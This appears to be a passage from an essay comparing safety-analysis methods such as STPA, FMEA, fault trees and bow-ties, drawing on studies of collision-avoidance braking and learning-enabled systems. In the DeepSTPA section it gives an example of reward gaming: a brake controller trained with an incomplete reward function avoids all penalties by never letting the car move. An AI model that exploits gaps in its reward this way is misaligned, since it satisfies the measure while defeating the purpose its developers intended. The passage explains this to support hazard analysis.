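The test favoured the bow-tie because Ryan Conmy and colleagues already knew what had happened. They expect other methods to identify responsible people even less completely, since a bow-tie at least names someone for each barrier. However, they had compared it with fault trees and functional hazard analysis, and they do not report trying STPA. They also point out that a manufacturer analysing its own car would not normally see proposing regulation as its job. A bow-tie is still a clear way to check known protections, but an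 analyst needs another method to look for missing ones.

### One braking system, two analysts

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) counted hazards found in advance, which neither Tempe study did. It examined a system that warns a driver of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver does not react. The system has radar, a camera, a controller that estimates the chance of a collision, and controllers for the brakes and the engine. One author had already analysed the system with STPA. A second, who had not seen the results, analysed it with FMEA, which starts from component failures.

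The STPA analyst found 22 hazards and the FMEA analyst 21. Sulaman and colleagues report that 13 were common to both, 9 came only from STPA and 8 only from FMEA. But their matching table lists 11 that came only from STPA, because two broad STPA hazards each correspond to two narrower FMEA hazards. If each broad hazard counts once, the lists share 11 hazards, STPA adds 11 and FMEA adds 8, for a total of 30. The study's percentages for each type of hazard fit these numbers and convert to the counts below. Some hazards belong to more than one type.

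| Type of hazard | STPA only | FMEA only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction between components | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Software | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Component failure | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Whole system | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

STPA therefore revealed all five known interaction hazards, and FMEA revealed three. This supports the claim that STPA is better at finding interactions, though by a margin of two hazards. The three hazards FMEA revealed contradict the claim that it cannot reveal software or interaction hazards at all.

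The hazards that only one analyst found are more informative than the totals. Three of them, all found by the STPA analyst, involved unnecessary automatic braking, the danger that worried Uber's engineers. STPA requires the analyst to ask what happens if each command comes at the wrong moment. Only the FMEA analyst noticed that the system might fail to hand the brakes back to the driver, a hazard with the highest risk score in the FMEA. The FMEA analyst also considered an attacker who impersonates a sensor.

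STPA produced more detailed causes, including delayed and corrupted messages. The researchers estimate that the two analyses took about the same time, but they did not measure it precisely. *Hazard analysis of collision avoidance system using STPA*, which reports the earlier half of the work, calls the effort moderate.

Only one analyst applied each method, so differences between the methods can't be separated from differences between the analysts. The STPA analyst was a researcher with five years' experience in the field, and the FMEA analyst had worked in industry for about 20 years. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods complement each other. This conclusion is well supported, because either method alone would have missed at least eight of the 30 hazards.

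### Twenty-one students and three systems

A controlled experiment can separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three teams of seven. Each team used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once, each time on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis, in which they had to write software safety requirements.

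| | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average "recall" | 23.1% | 32.6% | 44.3% |
| Types of requirement covered | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Average time | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

Recall normally means the share of all real items that a search finds, but Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided each method's requirements by the total that the students reported with all three methods. The three figures add up to exactly 100%, which can happen only if no two methods led to the same requirement or if the total counted duplicates separately. They therefore measure each method's share of the students' output. Students wrote about 1.4 times as many requirements with STPA as with FMEA but took 1.2 times as long, so they wrote only about 10% more per minute.

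Nobody checked how many of the requirements were correct or important. The study had only nine sessions, three for each method, and the STPA teams used nearly all of their two hours, so they might have found more requirements with extra time. The wider range of requirement types is better evidence for STPA than the number of requirements, because a team cannot widen the range by wording the same idea in several ways.

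Other comparisons had similar results. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (2018) found that combining STPA with a version for deliberate attacks can take longer than using an extended form of FMEA but can help analysts identify more hazards. For systems made of several interacting, software-heavy parts, *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* found STPA preferable to functional hazard analysis, which starts from the ways each function could go wrong.

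### Adapting the methods to machine learning

Most of these systems ran conventional software. If a brake controller has learned its behaviour, an analyst may trace a late command to the controller and find no rule to correct. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 studies that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. Only two modelled the development process as well as the system in operation, and all 31 treated the learned model as a single block.

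Qi and colleagues propose DeepSTPA, which extends the control structure in two ways. First, it covers the stages of development (preparing data, training, evaluation and deployment), and the analyst treats developers' decisions at each stage as control actions that can be unsafe. Second, it divides the model into its layers, the successive steps of calculation between input and output.

Their example is an emergency brake that learns by trial and error in simulation. Developers write a reward function that gives the program points for good behaviour and takes them away for bad. One of the unsafe control actions is an "incomplete reward function". For example, if the developers subtract 100 points for a collision and nothing for stopping on a clear road, the program can avoid every penalty by never letting the car move. An analyst who models only the finished car would find the needless braking,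 but might not trace it to the missing penalty.

One entry at the layer level concerns a filter that covers too large an area of its input, or moves across it in steps that are too wide, so that the model loses useful detail. The entry identifies something to investigate, but it is less convincing as hazard analysis because it does not establish that a hazard exists. An engineer cannot tell from a diagram whether a filter is too large for safe braking, and has to train and test the model to find out.

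Qi and colleagues, who invented DeepSTPA, rate it "comprehensive" at identifying hazards and causes and ordinary STPA "partial", but they give no count of hazards to support this. They also rate DeepSTPA high in cost and difficulty. The ordinary analysis they used for comparison showed only the sensors, controller and brakes, so DeepSTPA's larger diagram was bound to contain more commands. Ordinary control structures can already include developers, so DeepSTPA mainly contributes a list of development decisions that analysts would otherwise have to remember to include.

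HILLS similarly adapts HAZOP, the guide-word method, by dividing a system with learned components into three levels and applying HAZOP to each. Other researchers have changed which losses the analysis covers. Qi and colleagues' survey includes a privacy version of STPA that researchers applied to smart televisions and online health services, and PHASE extends STPA to harms beyond physical injury. The basic procedure can stay the same because only the list of losses changes.

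### Language models as assistants

These additions lengthen an analysis, which is one reason to use language models for part of the work. One of the 31 studies in Qi and colleagues' survey used ChatGPT to help with STPA for an autonomous vehicle. *FTA generation using GenAI with an Autonomy sensor Usecase* (2024) applies generative AI to fault trees for a sensor in a self-driving system. Carlucci and colleagues also used language models in their study of the coding agent.

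A good test of such an assistant measures both the wrong entries it adds and the hazards it misses. Suppose a model analyses the collision avoidance system and lists 40 hazards. Experts reject 10, match 18 to the 30 hazards that Sulaman and colleagues' two analysts found, and accept the other 12 as new. A quarter of the model's entries are then wrong, and it has missed 12 of the 30 known hazards, or 40%.

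The new entries also change the human scores. With 42 hazards now known, the STPA analyst's 22 drop from 73% of the total to 52%. An error rate therefore depends on how thoroughly people searched before the test, so a company should let its analysts finish their own list before they see the model's. If they start from the model's list, they may overlook the same hazards, and then comparing the lists won't reveal what the model missed.

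### Estimating what both analysts missed

Nobody has a complete list of a system's hazards to score the methods against, so in every comparison in this section, a method's "recall" arguably means little. A technique from biology partly addresses this problem. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists catch some, mark and release them, and then count the marked fish in a second catch.

In Sulaman and colleagues' study, the STPA analyst found 22 hazards. The FMEA analyst found 19, counting each broad hazard once, and these included 11, or half, of the STPA analyst's 22. If the FMEA analyst also found half of all the hazards, there are 19 / 0.5 = 38 in total. The two lists together contain 30, so about eight would be missing from both.

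This estimate assumes that a hazard found by one analyst is neither more nor less likely to be found by the other. If some hazards are obvious to everyone, the lists overlap more than they would by chance, and the true total is above 38. If the two methods tend to find different kinds of hazard, the lists overlap less, and the true total is below 38. The figure is rough, but a company can calculate it from any two independent analyses, and a small overlap is a good reason to keep looking for hazards.

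### Who runs the comparisons

Sulaman and colleagues note that the people who created or developed STPA carried out earlier comparisons of it with bottom-up methods such as FMEA. In one, a team including Leveson reanalysed a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans and identified 19 safety requirements missing from two official documents. In another, STPA identified all the causes in the fault trees for a Japanese cargo spacecraft, plus some that the fault trees did not include. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner are not neutral either, since they developed a software tool for STPA.

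The official analyses in these comparisons were real and engineers had relied on them, so they are a fair standard. But a second team usually has an advantage, because it can read the first team's results and knows it has to find something new. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (2014), an exchange on a safety engineers' mailing list, one participant pointed out that another such study had compared STPA with a worked example from an aerospace standard. A second participant replied that redoing a worked example is normal practice, but warned against generalising from it.

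Companies that use these methods have a reason to choose ones that work. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists fault trees, FMEA and STPA as available techniques, and suggests that STPA may be better at revealing dangerous interactions. Waymo's cars still drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026, so using STPA does not guarantee that a company will find or remove a particular interaction hazard.

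### Analysts who disagree

Results also depend on the analyst. Stanton drew a bow-tie of the Tempe crash, and so did Ryan Conmy and colleagues, but the two diagrams have little in common. Stanton's central event is the failure to detect a pedestrian, and the disabled Volvo braking is one of six threats that lead to it. In Ryan Conmy and colleagues' diagram, the central event is a pedestrian in the car's path, the only threat is a pedestrian crossing the road, and the disabled braking is a lost chance to make the outcome less severe. Both diagrams are defensible, but they would lead a company to check different things.

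This weakness is not specific to systems methods, since a bow-tie is a traditional method, but users still have to deal with it. The journal version of Stanton's study describes reliability and validity as arguably the most important criteria for judging a method, and finds little or no evidence of either for most of the eight methods. Sulaman and colleagues suggest giving each method to teams of three or four analysts. A company could also have two teams apply the same method separately, which would show how much of its hazard list depends on who wrote it.

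### Long lists without probabilities

*Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) reports 176 hazards and 129 unsafe scenarios for one fully automated vehicle. STPA has no step for ranking them. An analyst can add severity ratings, as Sulaman and colleagues did, but they rated 15 of their 22 hazards catastrophic, which gives an engineer little help in deciding where to start. They also rated a missing collision warning negligible because the automatic brakes should prevent the crash. Leveson and Thomas's worst-case rule is meant to discourage relying on a backup in this way. In the Tempe crash, the backup braking system was switched off.

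The method affects the length of the list less than this objection implies. In the collision avoidance study, STPA and FMEA produced almost the same number of hazards. STPA's supporters also argue that STPA analysts can stop tracing causes once they find an adequate safeguard, while FMEA analysts start by listing every failure.

FMEA ranks failures by a score. The analyst rates severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5 and multiplies the ratings, giving a score from 1 to 125. The failure to return the brakes to the driver scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. The attacker impersonating a sensor scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, which Sulaman and colleagues call misleading. A harmless fault that happens often could also score 1 × 5 × 3 = 15. The score combines three of the analyst's judgements and does not measure the probability of harm.

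The lack of probabilities in STPA matters most when a safety measure has a drawback, as with Uber's choice between late and needless braking. Analysts can fill this gap by combining STPA with other methods. Qi and colleagues' survey includes combinations with fault trees, a formal procedure for ranking options, and a technique for estimating how likely people are to perform a task correctly. These additions are only as reliable as their data. Analysts have to guess the probability of an interaction that nobody has seen yet, so a severity rating with a plain description of the uncertainty is less misleading than a precise figure.

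Developers also have to convince an assessor that their search was good enough. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Controlling interactions between components*, part of the University of York's guidance on autonomous systems, asks developers to identify and manage unsafe interactions. In November 2025, its entry on how to demonstrate this read "To be determined".
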